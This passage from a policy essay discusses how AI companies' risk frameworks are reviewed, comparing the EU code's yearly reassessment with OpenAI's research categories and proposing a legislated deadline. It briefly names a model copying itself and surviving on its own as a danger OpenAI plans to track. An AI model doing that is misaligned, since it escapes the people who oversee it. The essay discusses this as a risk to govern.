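Scheduled review is the least controversial remedy and the easiest to neglect. The EU code makes companies reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months and look a year ahead, but they are judging whether the framework suits the risks they have already identified. OpenAI's research categories are a better model for the list itself, because they work as a waiting list where dangers stay while the company develops scenarios and tests, and it reviews them periodically. OpenAI doesn't say how long a danger may stay there. It plans to make a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own a tracked category, for example, but gives no date.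 A legislature that adopted the idea could set a deadline, after which officials would have to add the danger to the list or publish their reasons for leaving it off.
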